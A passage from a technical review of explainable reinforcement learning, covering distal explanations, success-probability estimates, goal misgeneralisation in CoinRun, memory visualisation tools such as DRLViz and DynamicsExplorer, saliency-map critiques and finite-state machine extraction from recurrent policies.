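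The labels sound more psychological than their definitions. A car "ignores" pedestrians if it is travelling at that speed, has one ahead and does anything other than brake. It may have failed to detect the person or correctly predicted that they would wait. The data also lack the colour of traffic lights, so the researchers assumed every light was red. A car that drives correctly through a green light therefore counts as not carrying out the desire to stop. These labels are useful flags for a safety inspector to follow up, but I_d alone can't show why the car acted as it did.

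### Explaining one action by the next

People often explain an action by what it makes possible. In a preliminary study for *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 30 people wrote 240 explanations of agents playing the strategy game StarCraft II. References to future actions were the third most common element, after actions and features of the game. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, where one event enables a second, which causes a third.

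The method builds such explanations from several parts:

1. A tree surrogate gives the tests that led to the current action. It has only as many leaves as there are actions.
2. A causal graph, which the researchers drew by hand, shows how actions affect the game and which effects bring reward. The method discards any test on a feature that lies off the current action's causal chain.
3. A recurrent network, trained on records of earlier states and actions, predicts the later action that the current one enables. This network belongs to the explanation and is not the agent's own memory.
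4. A template combines the results into a sentence.

For example, the explanation for training a soldier instead of building barracks is that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 units, that training one will let it attack, and that its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

The tree makes the explanation a partial account of why the agent chose its actions. An earlier version of the method used equations describing the effects of actions, so it explained why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. The new account is only partial because the tree learns from records made throughout the agent's training, including a period when the agent still played badly. The stated goal also comes from the hand-drawn graph, so it reflects what the designers rewarded.

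The researchers measured how often each model predicted the agent's next action, averaged over 100 episodes after training:

| Task | Earlier causal model (best version) | Small tree | Tree without size limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% | 86.2% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% | 69.3% |
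| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% | 86.0% |

The small trees did better than the earlier model on every task, though by less than one percentage point in LunarLander. Removing the size limit helped little and made the StarCraft result much worse, possibly because the larger tree fitted chance patterns in the training records. The new part of the explanation is the recurrent network's prediction of the later action, and none of these figures measures how accurate that prediction is.

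### What people learned from the explanations

For the main study, the researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and kept 90 after excluding 16 others for careless answers. The participants watched agents in three scenarios built with StarCraft II: an attack on an enemy base, a rescue, and a building task in which the person helps the agent. Each person saw one scenario without explanations, one with the earlier causal explanations and one with distal explanations. The pairing of scenarios with explanations varied between people, with 30 people in each combination.

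After watching video clips and asking "why" and "why not" questions, participants answered four test questions per scenario. For the attack and the rescue, they predicted the agent's next action from three options or chose "I don't know". In the building task, they said what they themselves would do next. Their scores were:

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal explanation | Distal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
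| Attack | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(For causal explanations in the attack, the paper gives 53% in one comparison and 50% in another.)

Distal explanations did significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios. They did significantly better than causal explanations only in the building task (p < 0.001). The difference was inconclusive in the rescue (p = 0.095) and could easily be chance in the attack (p = 0.297). Causal explanations showed no clear advantage over no explanation, except in the attack, where one test gave p = 0.019 and another gave p = 0.056.

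Participants also rated how complete, sufficient and satisfying the explanations were, and how much they helped understanding. In the building task, 40% to 42% gave distal explanations the top mark on each measure, compared with 18% to 23% for causal ones. In the attack task, only the difference in sufficiency was significant, with 56% for distal explanations and 40% for causal ones. In the rescue task, no differences were significant, and causal explanations scored slightly higher on three of the four measures.

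So the evidence for adding the later action comes mostly from one scenario, in which participants answered a different question. Someone can know which move would help the agent without being able to predict the agent's own move. It makes sense that naming the next step would help a partner who has to take it, but the researchers say they don't yet know why the benefit was so much larger in that scenario. They found no significant correlation between experience with StarCraft II and scores (p = 0.133).

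Drawing the causal graph by hand is a practical obstacle. The researchers did so for each of their tasks, but acknowledge that it may be infeasible for larger ones.

### The probability of success

A much simpler way to explain an action is to give its chance of reaching the goal. In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) want a robot to report, for example, that it went left because that gives a 73.6% chance of success, since a Q-value of −0.181 would mean nothing to most users. The paper compares three ways to estimate this chance.

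The memory-based method stores every state and action the agent passes through. For each pair, it divides the number of transitions that belonged to successful episodes by the total:

$P_s = \frac{T_s}{T_t}$

If the robot turned right from the first room 100 times during training and 70 of those turns were in episodes that reached the goal, the estimate is 70%. But the estimate can lag behind the agent's performance. If 20 of the first 50 turns led to success and all of the last 50 did, the estimate is still 70%, even though the trained robot now always succeeds. The stored list also grows with the number of episodes.

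A learned estimate needs one extra number for each state and action, so it doubles the memory of an agent that keeps its Q-values in a table. After every step, the agent moves this number toward its value at the next step, or toward 1 if it has reached the goal and 0 if it has failed. This resembles Q-learning, but without discounting and with success in place of reward.

The third method stores nothing extra and converts the Q-value directly:

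$\hat{P}_s = (1-\sigma)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R^T} + 1\right)$

Here $R^T$ is the reward for success and $\sigma$ is the degree of randomness in the robot's movements. Results below 0 are set to 0, and results above 1 are set to 1.

Cruz and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated robot that had to cross several rooms to reach a table without leaving through an exit. They treated the memory-based figure as the reference. The Q-value formula came closest to it, with a typical error (root mean squared error) of about 7 to 10 percentage points. The learned estimate was off by about 10 to 13 points. For comparison, they also added random noise to a copy of the reference. For one action, the learned estimate was slightly further from the reference than this noisy copy.

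The success of the Q-value formula is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose its shape to fit the other two methods. It was derived by estimating the number of steps to the reward, which isn't the same as the chance of getting there. If an agent is certain to succeed but has 20 discounts of 0.9 ahead, its Q-value is about 0.12 of the final reward, and the formula gives it a 54% chance. If an agent's next action has an even chance of success and failure carries no penalty, its Q-value is half the reward, and the formula gives 85%. The estimates may be adequate in a small building where all routes have similar lengths, but they aren't probabilities of success in general.

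A count or a learned estimate is therefore safer where feasible. Cruz and colleagues used only the Q-value formula in a harder task, where a robot arm sorted six objects from camera images. The formula gave a 59% chance of success for grabbing an object and 38% for moving left, but they had no count of successes to check these figures against. Their trial with a real robot and a user was only a proof of concept.

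Even accurate probabilities can fail to explain a choice when every action is about equally likely to succeed. By the end of training, this was true of all three actions in the robot's first room, because the robot could reach the table by either route and waiting did little harm. Yau and colleagues proved that Q-values have the same limitation.

### When two goals fit the same record

All of these methods face a problem when two goals lead to the same behaviour in every recorded episode. Because a tree depends only on the recordings it is fitted to, it would be the same for either goal, however many leaves it has and however accurate its predictions are.

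The best-known example comes from Langosco and colleagues' 2022 experiments with CoinRun, a platform game in which the character runs from left to right past obstacles. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and reaching the end required the same actions. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end. The agents could still avoid obstacles, but they pursued a different goal from the one the reward was meant to teach, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

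Suppose an observer proposes both goals, reaching the end and touching the coin, for a policy graph built from 100 training episodes, 95 of them successful. Both goals would have an intention value of 0.95 at the start of a level. The agent then plays 20 more levels with the coin moved, reaching the end in 19 and touching the coin in four. In these levels the values are 0.95 for the end and 0.2 for the coin, which is strong evidence against the coin as the goal. But if the graph's features leave out the coin's position, the graph combines all 120 episodes, and the values are 0.95 and 0.825, which makes the difference look minor.

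The methods would respond to the moved coin in different ways:

| Method | Source of the goal | Effect of moving the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Local tree surrogate | The reader's interpretation | A new tree, grown from the changed level, shows the agent running past |
| TripleTree | The reader's interpretation | New recordings show routes to the end and lower values |
| Intention-aware policy graph | The observer's proposals | New recordings separate the two goals, if the observer proposed both |
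| Distal explanation | The reward in a hand-drawn graph | The stated goal is still the coin |
| Probability of success | The designer's definition of success | A count of successes falls, but no other goal appears |

Local tree surrogates have an advantage here because they can query the policy in a situation it has never encountered, provided the simulator can produce it. Methods that use only recordings cannot cover that situation until someone runs the experiment. An estimate of success based on Q-values could stay high while the agent misses the coin, if the network still predicts a reward at the end of the level.

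Moving the coin doesn't fully identify the agent's goal. An agent that runs past the coin may be trying to reach the end of the level, or it may just keep moving right. A level that ends on the left can distinguish these two goals, but other candidates would need other tests. An experiment can only distinguish between goals that would lead to different behavior in it, so the support for a claim about an agent's goal depends on which alternatives were tested.

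The problem also arises in ordinary data. Under the definitions of Montese and colleagues, a car that brakes near a crosswalk with a pedestrian and a traffic light ahead fulfils two desires at once, one concerning the pedestrian and the other the light. Drives with only a pedestrian or only a light would help to separate the two desires, as would the colour of the light, which the data don't include.

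Sometimes two goals can be distinguished only by what is in the agent's memory. In the T-maze with a vanishing cue, an agent halfway along the corridor may already be committed to turning left. A policy graph built from current observations merges this agent with one that will turn right and gives each turn an intention value of 0.5, however many recordings it uses. Mern and colleagues' method could do better if each simulated copy carried the agent's hidden state along with the state of the maze, much as their version for partially observable tasks already carries a belief. Every copy would then turn the same way at the junction, and the tree would predict the turn correctly, but it wouldn't show where in the hidden state the cue was.

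## Expert case studies with visual displays of memory

Researchers have to look inside a recurrent agent's hidden state to find where it stores information such as the T-maze cue, and several groups have built interactive displays for this. Most of the evidence about these displays comes from case studies, in which a few experts explore a trained agent and report what they notice.

### A heat map of 128 numbers

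*DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) studies an agent in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom. The agent has to collect green armour, red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere, in that order. It receives a reward of 0.5 for each correct item and a penalty of 0.0001 for every step. Taking an item out of order brings a penalty of 0.25 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts until the agent succeeds or 525 steps have passed. The walls, the items and the agent start in random places, and the agent sees only the 90 degrees in front of it. It therefore has to remember which items it has collected, and would benefit from remembering where it saw the others.

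The agent's hidden state has 128 entries, each between −1 and 1. DRLViz draws them as a heat map with one row per entry and one column per step, up to 67,200 cells. Negative values are blue, positive values are orange, and values near zero are grey. An entry that stores a lasting fact should appear as a long stripe of one colour, while an entry that reacts to whatever is in view should change colour often.

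The order of the rows has no meaning at first, so users can sort them by four criteria, either over the whole episode or over a chosen interval:

- **Activation:** $\sum_{t=1}^{n} |h_{t,i}|$, the total size of entry $i$ over $n$ steps.
- **Change:** $\sum_{t=1}^{n-1} |h_{t,i} - h_{t+1,i}|$, the total movement from one step to the next.
- **Stable:** the reverse of change, so that the entries that move least come first.
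- **Similar:** $\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_{t,i} - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \in K} h_{t,i}\right|$, the gap between an entry's average over the episode and its average over an interval $K$ of $k$ steps.

Three imaginary entries over 500 steps show how much the choice matters. The interval for the last column is the first 200 steps.

| Entry | Activation | Change | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag: −0.9 for 200 steps, then +0.9 | 450 | 1.8 | 1.08 |
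| Flicker: alternates between −0.5 and +0.5 | 250 | 499 | 0 |
| Unused: always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sorting by change puts the flicker first, and sorting by stability puts the unused entry first. The "similar" criterion has a misleading name, but it best separates the flag from the other two, provided the user has already picked the right interval.

Below the heat map, DRLViz plots measurements from the simulator on the same time axis, including the agent's health, when it collects an item, and whether an item is in view and in what direction. Users can drag these lines over the heat map to look for rows with a matching pattern. Two other measures are meant to reveal hesitation: the change in the agent's orientation over three consecutive steps, and the ambiguity of its decision, defined as 1 minus the variance of the five action probabilities. Jaunet and colleagues give ambiguity a range from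 0 (sure) to 1 (unsure), but the variance is only 0.16 when the agent is completely certain, or 0.2 by the formula for samples, so ambiguity can't fall below about 0.8 unless the tool rescales it.

The last main view is a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map in which each dot represents the whole hidden state at one step. The t-SNE algorithm is designed to place steps with similar hidden states close together. A user can draw a loop around a cluster of dots, and the heat map then shows only those steps.

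### What three experts saw

The evaluation of DRLViz used 20 recorded episodes and three experts in reinforcement learning. Each expert watched a ten-minute demonstration and then explored the data for 35 minutes while thinking aloud. Expert 1 had built the model, designed the task and been the main collaborator on DRLViz. His approval of the tool is therefore weak evidence that it is useful, though his observations about the agent may still be right.

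Expert 1 looked at the stretch between the health pack and the final item. When he sorted the rows by change, he noticed two that were blue during this stretch and grey for the rest of the episode. He took them for flags recording that the agent has the health pack and should now look for the sphere. However, both rows became active four steps before the agent picked up the pack. They may mean that the pack is close, or that the agent is about to reach it, and one episode isn't enough to tell which.

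He also saw the agent turn right for almost 15 steps in a row. The replay showed it turning around to get out of a dead end, and he found a second interval in which it escaped from the same one. He concluded that the agent's memory did not contain the dead end. That is plausible, but the agent might instead have stored the dead end and failed to use the information when it chose a route.

Expert 2 found a row that became active when the agent first saw the health pack and stayed active until the agent had collected both the pack and the red armour. He interpreted the row as a flag that the agent had seen the pack. In one episode, the agent came across the sphere too early to collect it. The saliency map did not highlight the sphere and the heat map showed no visible change, but both responded when the agent met the sphere again at the end. Expert 2 first thought that the agent had not perceived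 the sphere, and later concluded that the agent had ignored it on purpose. The display fits both explanations, but the difference matters because an agent that ignores an item on purpose has recognised it and could have stored its position.

Expert 3 started by circling a cluster in the t-SNE plot, which he found ran from the start of the episode until the green armour came into view. One row was blue throughout this period and orange afterwards, so he took it to record whether the agent had seen the green armour. Then he checked other episodes. In one, the row started grey with no armour in view, whereas in the original episode the red armour had been visible from the start. In another, the green armour was visible from the start and the row was always orange. He decided that the row records whether the agent has seen any armour. He added that it also records whether the agent has collected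 the green armour, because it stayed orange after the agent did so, even with the red armour still in view.

This was the most careful check in the evaluation, and it quickly overturned the first interpretation. The new interpretation is more complicated and so far fits only the episodes that prompted it. It would be more convincing if it also predicted the row's colour in episodes Expert 3 had not yet looked at.

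Jaunet and colleagues write that DRLViz may be unable to confirm or refute these findings, and that the findings are hints for hypotheses to study outside the tool, for example with statistics.

All three experts agreed overall that the agent pursues one item at a time, and that its memory holds which items it has collected, not where it saw the others. This explains behaviour over a whole episode, which most trees do not. The claim about positions is weaker, because a network can spread a position over many entries, none of which would stand out as a stripe. If the agent stores no positions, an earlier glimpse of the sphere should not help it find the sphere later. Researchers could test this by comparing how long the agent takes to reach the sphere from similar distances with and without such a glimpse.

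The paper does contain one experiment that changed an agent's memory, though with a different agent and an easier task, collecting health packs to survive. Jaunet and colleagues kept the half of this agent's 512 hidden-state entries with the highest activation and set the rest to zero. Over 100 episodes, the agent survived for an average of 494 steps, compared with 504 with its full memory, and collected about 38 health packs in both cases. So the agent could do without half of its entries in that task. Jaunet and colleagues did not switch off the supposed flags in the four-item agent, so the role of those flags remains untested.

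### What a projection distorts

All the experts rated the t-SNE plot as the most useful view, though it is also the hardest to interpret correctly. Any flat picture of the hidden states has to misrepresent some distances, because at most three points on a page can all be the same distance from each other, while 129 can in a space with 128 dimensions. t-SNE mainly preserves which points are close neighbours, so the size of a cluster and the gap between two clusters don't reliably show how different the hidden states are.

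Even a plot that accurately shows the distances between hidden states could hide the information that determines the agent's action. Suppose a T-maze agent stores the cue in one entry of its hidden state, as −0.9 or +0.9, and uses the other 127 to track its position. Two hidden states at the same position with opposite cues are 1.8 apart, while two with the same cue at different positions, where each of the 127 entries differs by 0.2, are $\sqrt{127 \times 0.2^2} \approx 2.25$ apart. The plot would tend to group the steps by position, and the difference in cue, which decides the turn, would be hard to see.

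Steps can also cluster together just because they are close in time, since a hidden state often changes little from one step to the next. Expert 3's cluster was one unbroken stretch of the episode. He thought it represented the agent's first objective, but a memory that changes slowly could produce a similar cluster without any objective.

An earlier use of t-SNE was better supported because the researchers compared the plot with known facts about the games. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) recorded 120,000 game states from deep Q-networks that played Atari games, along with the 512 activations in each network's last layer. These networks had no recurrent memory and received a few recent frames as input, so the plots show how the network represents its current input. The researchers coloured the dots by hand-designed features, such as the oxygen level in Seaquest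 or the number of missing bricks in Breakout.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. In three clusters, the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall, and once it entered these clusters it stayed in them until the tunnel was finished. Another cluster came from a bug in the game software that sometimes let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states the same high value as states with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the network represents how the game behaves and not only how the screen looks.

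They also automated part of the work with an algorithm that assigned each step to a cluster, based partly on the steps just before and after it, and then counted the moves between clusters. The result is a graph of 15 to 25 nodes, somewhat like the finite-state machines that other researchers extract from recurrent networks. None of 10,000 graphs built from random clusters scored better on all the paper's criteria, although random clusters are an easy standard to beat. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, a later paper on saliency maps, objects that people without a background in machine learning can learn very little from t-SNE clusters.

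### DynamicsExplorer: many episodes and one expert

*DynamicsExplorer* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses principal component analysis (PCA) instead of t-SNE. PCA rotates the data so that the first few axes, or components, hold most of the variation, and researchers can convert its results back into the original hidden state. The agent tilts a circular maze to roll a ball through a series of gates to the centre, and its hidden state has 256 entries. The heat map has one row per component, with enough components to cover more than 90% of the variation.

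PCA ranks components by how much they vary, which may have little to do with what they do. DynamicsExplorer therefore also calculates how much each component contributes to the score of each action:

$c_j = h'_{(j)} M^{-1} W$

Here $h'_{(j)}$ is the rotated hidden state with every component except $j$ set to zero, $M^{-1}$ rotates it back, and $W$ holds the weights that convert a hidden state into action scores. Since this conversion is a weighted sum, the contributions add up to the full scores, apart from a constant.

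He et al. found that some components with high values contributed little to the chosen action. This casts doubt on DRLViz's description of the entries with the highest activation as the ones most involved in decisions. Jaunet et al. had argued that modern training methods make large values very unlikely in features the network doesn't use. A component that contributes little to the current action may still affect later actions through the next hidden state, but neither display shows this.

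The tool's practical success came from comparing many episodes. The team trained the agent at one level of friction and then tested it in 120 episodes, using 12 starting positions at each of 10 friction levels. At low friction, the ball sometimes rolled past a gate, mainly when it started at the top right of the maze. This surprised the expert who had built the model, because he expected the starting position to make no difference. The team then trained the agent for another 300 steps with the ball always starting there, and the overshooting stopped. Extra training from random positions took about 10,000 more steps to achieve the same. This is good evidence that the overview of trajectories helps with debugging, though this debugging did not require reading the agent's memory.

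The evidence about memory is weaker. The researchers found components of the hidden state whose values differed between an episode with overshooting and one without. They searched for the same pattern elsewhere, and the six closest matches all came from the original model and showed overshooting near the same gate. They conclude that the pattern contributed to the failure. But the hidden state also reflects the ball's position and motion, so the pattern may be a record of a ball that was already moving too fast. In another case, two components tracked the ball's position and the maze's tilt near one gate, and both contributed to the action there. The researchers could not extend this finding to the rest of the maze. They also note that the tool does not display the network's cell state, a second store that serves as its long-term memory.

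### Displays of states, memory and training

Other tools address different objects, and some of them show no memory at all.

*Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues, 2024) describes a display intended for people without expertise. The method compresses the game images, groups images that are similar and close in time, and links the groups into a path of major states. It needs only the images, so it works for any agent, but it would produce the same path for two agents that see the same images and remember different things. In a pilot study, nine people matched an animation to one of six agents' paths. The researchers found no significant difference from full animations in accuracy, confidence or difficulty, but with nine people they could have missed any difference that wasn't large.

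Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023) interviewed reinforcement learning experts before showing them their tool, *VISITOR*. None of the experts regularly used explanation tools such as saliency maps, and they generally did not expect much benefit from examining individual values in a network. VISITOR therefore shows how similar the activations are in different states, and lets users compare agents and stages of training. DRLIVE, from *Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is closer to DRLViz. It displays the memory of recurrent Atari agents and also lets users alter the model, which is a step towards testing their interpretations. *ReLVis*, by Saldanha, Praggastis and colleagues, displays the training process, including which settings lead to good results and how behaviour changes during training.

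| Tool or method | What it shows | Coverage | Who tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRLViz | Memory | One episode at a time, from 20 | Three experts |
| DynamicsExplorer | Memory and the ball's path | 120 episodes, with pairs compared in detail | One expert |
| Zahavy and colleagues | Network's response to its current input | Many episodes | The researchers |
| Takagi and colleagues | Observed states | One replay from each of six agents | Nine non-experts |
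| VISITOR | States, activations and stages of training | Many episodes and agents | Eight experts |
| ReLVis | Training | Many training runs | The researchers, in three use cases |

The number of episodes a user examines affects what they can conclude. Expert 3 revised his interpretation only because he opened more episodes, and DRLViz leaves it to the user to decide whether to do that. DynamicsExplorer lets users search all its episodes for a pattern, which makes it easier to find a case that contradicts a first impression.

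### Why a visible pattern may not cause an action

Two entries in a T-maze agent's hidden state, $h_1$ and $h_2$, might both store the cue as −0.9 for right and +0.9 for left, while the policy turns left if $3h_1 + 0h_2$ is positive. Their rows in the heat map would be identical, and each would predict the turn perfectly. But reversing the sign of $h_1$ just before the turn would make the agent turn the other way, while reversing $h_2$ would have no effect. A third entry might rise steadily along the corridor and peak at the junction without affecting the direction of the turn. The heat map alone cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers also alter the memory directly or calculate measures such as recall density.

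Researchers who use saliency maps often skip this step. For *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps. Forty of these claims proposed an explanation, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were too vague to test. For example, Zahavy and colleagues wrote that the agent in one Seaquest image noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues ask how anyone could show such a "misunderstanding" to be false. One way to make the claim testable would be to replace the diver with an enemy and check whether the agent acts the same way.

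Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results. They test three such claims by changing the game itself. Saliency methods usually blur or mask pixels, which can create images the game would never produce, whereas moving an object inside the game keeps the image realistic.

The first claim was that a Breakout agent had learned to aim at tunnels, because its saliency map lit up around one. The highlight weakened when the researchers moved the bricks sideways in one direction and strengthened when they moved them in the other, so it depended on the tunnel's position. This undermines the map as evidence for the claim but does not settle whether the agent aims at tunnels, because the experiment measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

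In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency map highlighted the displayed score. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, or replaced it at intervals with zero or a random number. All four changes altered the reward, usually because the agent died early, so the score did affect its behaviour. But the saliency of the score stayed almost the same and did not indicate which changes would do the most harm.

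The last claim was that the Amidar agent attends more to enemies when they are near. In the recorded episode, distance and saliency were weakly negatively correlated (−0.28) for one of the five enemies. When the researchers moved that enemy nearer or further away, the correlation was only −0.03, so something other than distance probably caused the link in the recording.

These agents had no recurrent memory. Atrey and colleagues expect much of their approach to carry over to agents that have one, but warn that repeated changes would work badly because the agent can remember the earlier ones. Researchers would need to restore the original hidden state before each new change. With that precaution, Expert 1's claim about DRLViz could be put in the form they recommend: two entries turn blue when the agent stores the fact that it holds the health pack, and this stored fact makes it look for the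 sphere. If that is right, holding those two entries at their blue values before the agent has the pack should make it go straight for the sphere, a mistake that would end the episode.

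## Turning a recurrent agent's memory into a finite-state machine

The experts who used DRLViz looked for entries in the hidden state that acted as flags, such as "has the health pack". If an agent's memory holds only a few such facts, a short list of memory states can replace the long vector of numbers. A table can then show which state follows each combination of state and observation. Together, the states and the table form a Moore machine, in which each state has one action.

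The T-maze with a vanishing cue needs five states:

| Memory state | Action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None yet | A left cue leads to "cue was left", a right cue to "cue was right" |
| Cue was left | Move forward | The corridor changes nothing; the junction leads to "at junction, left" |
| Cue was right | Move forward | The corridor changes nothing; the junction leads to "at junction, right" |
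| At junction, left | Turn left | The episode ends |
| At junction, right | Turn right | The episode ends |

The machine updates its memory before it acts, so the start state needs no action. A reader can see the next action and the past event that led to it.

### Quantized bottleneck insertion

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extract machines like this from trained agents. Their method relies on autoencoders, which are pairs of networks. An encoder $E$ compresses a vector into a short code, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds the vector from the code. Here the method also rounds every entry of the code to −1, 0 or 1:

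$b(x) = D(\text{quantize}(E(x)))$

The steps are:

1. Run the trained agent and record two vectors at every step, the features that the network extracts from the observation and the hidden state.
2. Train one autoencoder on the features and another on the hidden states, until each rebuilds its inputs closely.
3. Insert both into the network. The first goes between the feature extractor and the recurrent part. The second goes on the loop that carries the hidden state to the next step.
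4. If the score drops, fine-tune the modified network to reproduce the original's action probabilities on the recorded runs.
5. Run the modified network and tabulate which memory code and action follow each combination of memory code and observation code.
6. Minimise the machine. A standard algorithm from 1959 merges states wherever this leaves the recorded actions unchanged, and observations with identical effects also merge.

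A code with four entries has 3⁴ = 81 possible values and one with 64 entries has about 3.4 × 10³⁰, but only the values that occur in the runs become states.

Rounding makes the autoencoders harder to train. The usual function for squeezing a number into the range from −1 to 1, tanh, is steep around zero, so few outputs settle there. Koul and colleagues use a function that is flat at zero:

$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$

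For an input of 0.2, tanh gives 0.20 and $\phi$ gives 0.03. Rounding also blocks gradients, because a small change to a number usually leaves its rounded value the same. Training therefore uses the straight-through estimator, which calculates updates as if rounding left numbers unchanged.

Earlier methods built a machine separate from the network. Koul and colleagues insert the discrete parts into the network itself, which they see as an advantage. The network is still the original when the parts are inserted, but fine-tuning then changes it, so the result is a copy that needs checking like any other surrogate.

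### Tests with a known answer

In Koul and colleagues' Mode Counter tasks, the environment is in one of four modes at every step, and the agent must pick the matching action. The agent sees only a number between 0 and 1, not the mode itself. At some steps the number falls in the quarter of that range assigned to the current mode, and at all others it is random.

| Task | When the number reveals the mode | What the agent needs | Smallest correct machine |
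|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | At every step, and the mode can change each time | The current observation | 4 states, 4 observations |
| Blind | Never, but the order of modes is fixed | Memory | 10 states, 1 observation |
| Tracker | Only at the first step of each mode | Both | 10 states, 4 observations |

Tracker is the hardest because the agent has to count steps to know when the next number is worth reading.

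The researchers tried four combinations of code sizes on each task. In 11 of the 12 cases, the modified network scored perfectly, sometimes after fine-tuning, and minimisation produced exactly the smallest correct machine. (For one Blind network, the paper lists 5 states before minimisation and 10 after, which must be a misprint.)

The exception was Tracker with four entries in each code, where the score stayed at 98%. The score was perfect with either autoencoder alone, so the problem came from their combined errors. This 2% error left the extracted machine with 50 states after minimisation instead of 10, and a reader who didn't know the right answer could not have told which states were spurious.

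Results were similar on the Tomita grammars, seven standard rules for accepting or rejecting strings of 0s and 1s, and most of the machines were exact. For the rule that both digits must appear an even number of times, a code of 16 entries gave the correct four states, while a code of eight gave 115 states and 96% accuracy. A machine needs only three states to check the rule that the counts of 1s and 0s must differ by a multiple of three, but the extracted machines had 11 or 12. The original network was itself only 99% accurate on that rule.

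### Six Atari agents

Nobody knew in advance what the machines for Atari agents should look like. These are the results with 64 entries in the memory code and 400 in the observation code:

| Game | Original score | Score on insertion | Score after fine-tuning | Memory states before and after minimisation | Observations before and after minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373 → 3 | 372 → 10 |
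| Freeway | 21 | 21 | Not needed | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | Not needed | 49 → 33 | 1 → 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 98 | 100 | 2,621 → 14 | 2,605 → 119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25 | 415 | 1,888 → 8 | 1,871 → 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365 | 1,235 | 1,625 → 12 | 1,620 → 29 |

Even with the best code sizes, the machines earned only 55% of the original score in Breakout and 79% in Space Invaders. Koul and colleagues traced the loss to rare situations that the autoencoders reconstructed badly. For example, the player has to press "fire" to continue after clearing the first wall in Breakout, and the modified network never did. The training runs already included random actions to add variety, but this did not prevent the failure. An explanation taken from that machine would be wrong about what the original agent does after clearing the wall.

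The Freeway agent ignored the screen and always moved up. The Bowling agent also ignored the screen, playing a fixed opening and then repeating a loop of actions, which Koul and colleagues say is hard to notice by watching. The Pong agent appeared to use no memory, because a given observation always led to the same state, whatever came before it. They classed the other three agents as using both memory and observations.

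The Pong result is odd because the network received one frame at a time and would normally need memory to tell which way the ball is moving. A likely explanation is that these versions of the games are deterministic. If every run unfolds in nearly the same way, one frame can be enough to identify the point in the game. The table before minimisation has 373 × 372 cells (about 139,000), and repeated runs of one deterministic game will leave most of them blank. The algorithm can merge states that differ only in blank cells. The small machine therefore shows that a policy without memory could have produced the recorded play, but it doesn't show that the network used no memory.

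### What minimisation hides

The T-maze machine shows how merging can obscure a state's meaning. The agent never sees the corridor or the junction in the start state, and it never sees a cue after leaving that state. The cells that would distinguish "start" from "cue was left" are therefore blank, so the two states can merge. The new machine has four states and still turns the correct way every time, because it treats the cue as left unless a right cue appears. But the merged state means both "no cue yet" and "the cue was left".

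Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found the same problem in real machines. In MsPacman, a single state of the minimised machine responded to four different frames: one from early in the game, one from near the end, one with a ghost right beside the player and one with no threat nearby. Two of the researchers had helped to invent the method, but the team concluded that minimised machines are a poor starting point for understanding a policy in any depth.

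Their alternative starts from the large machine and simplifies only the drawing. It replaces each chain of states that have a single successor with one arrow labelled with the chain's length. It also folds loops that the agent runs through only once into the chain, and merges parallel arrows between the same two states. The remaining states are the decision points, where the observation determines what comes next.

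To see what a decision depends on, the researchers compare two frames that lead to different branches and calculate how much each pixel contributes to the difference between the frames' codes. They then test whether the decision matters by "functional pruning", which removes the least used branch and sends the agent down the most common one instead. They keep the cut if the agent scores about as well as before.

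| Task | States | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | Decision points in the minimised machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Boxing | 1,097 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Breakout | 1,659 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| MsPacman | 895 | 34 | 0 | 9 |
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Seaquest | 2,244 | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 0 | 11 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
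| LunarLander | 1,389 | 249 | 230 | 19 |

Fixed sequences of actions could replace all seven Atari policies without losing a point. The same was true of agents trained with R2D2, a stronger algorithm. Boxing is the clearest evidence for the objection to minimisation, because its large machine never branched, while the minimised version seemed to make decisions in 14 states.

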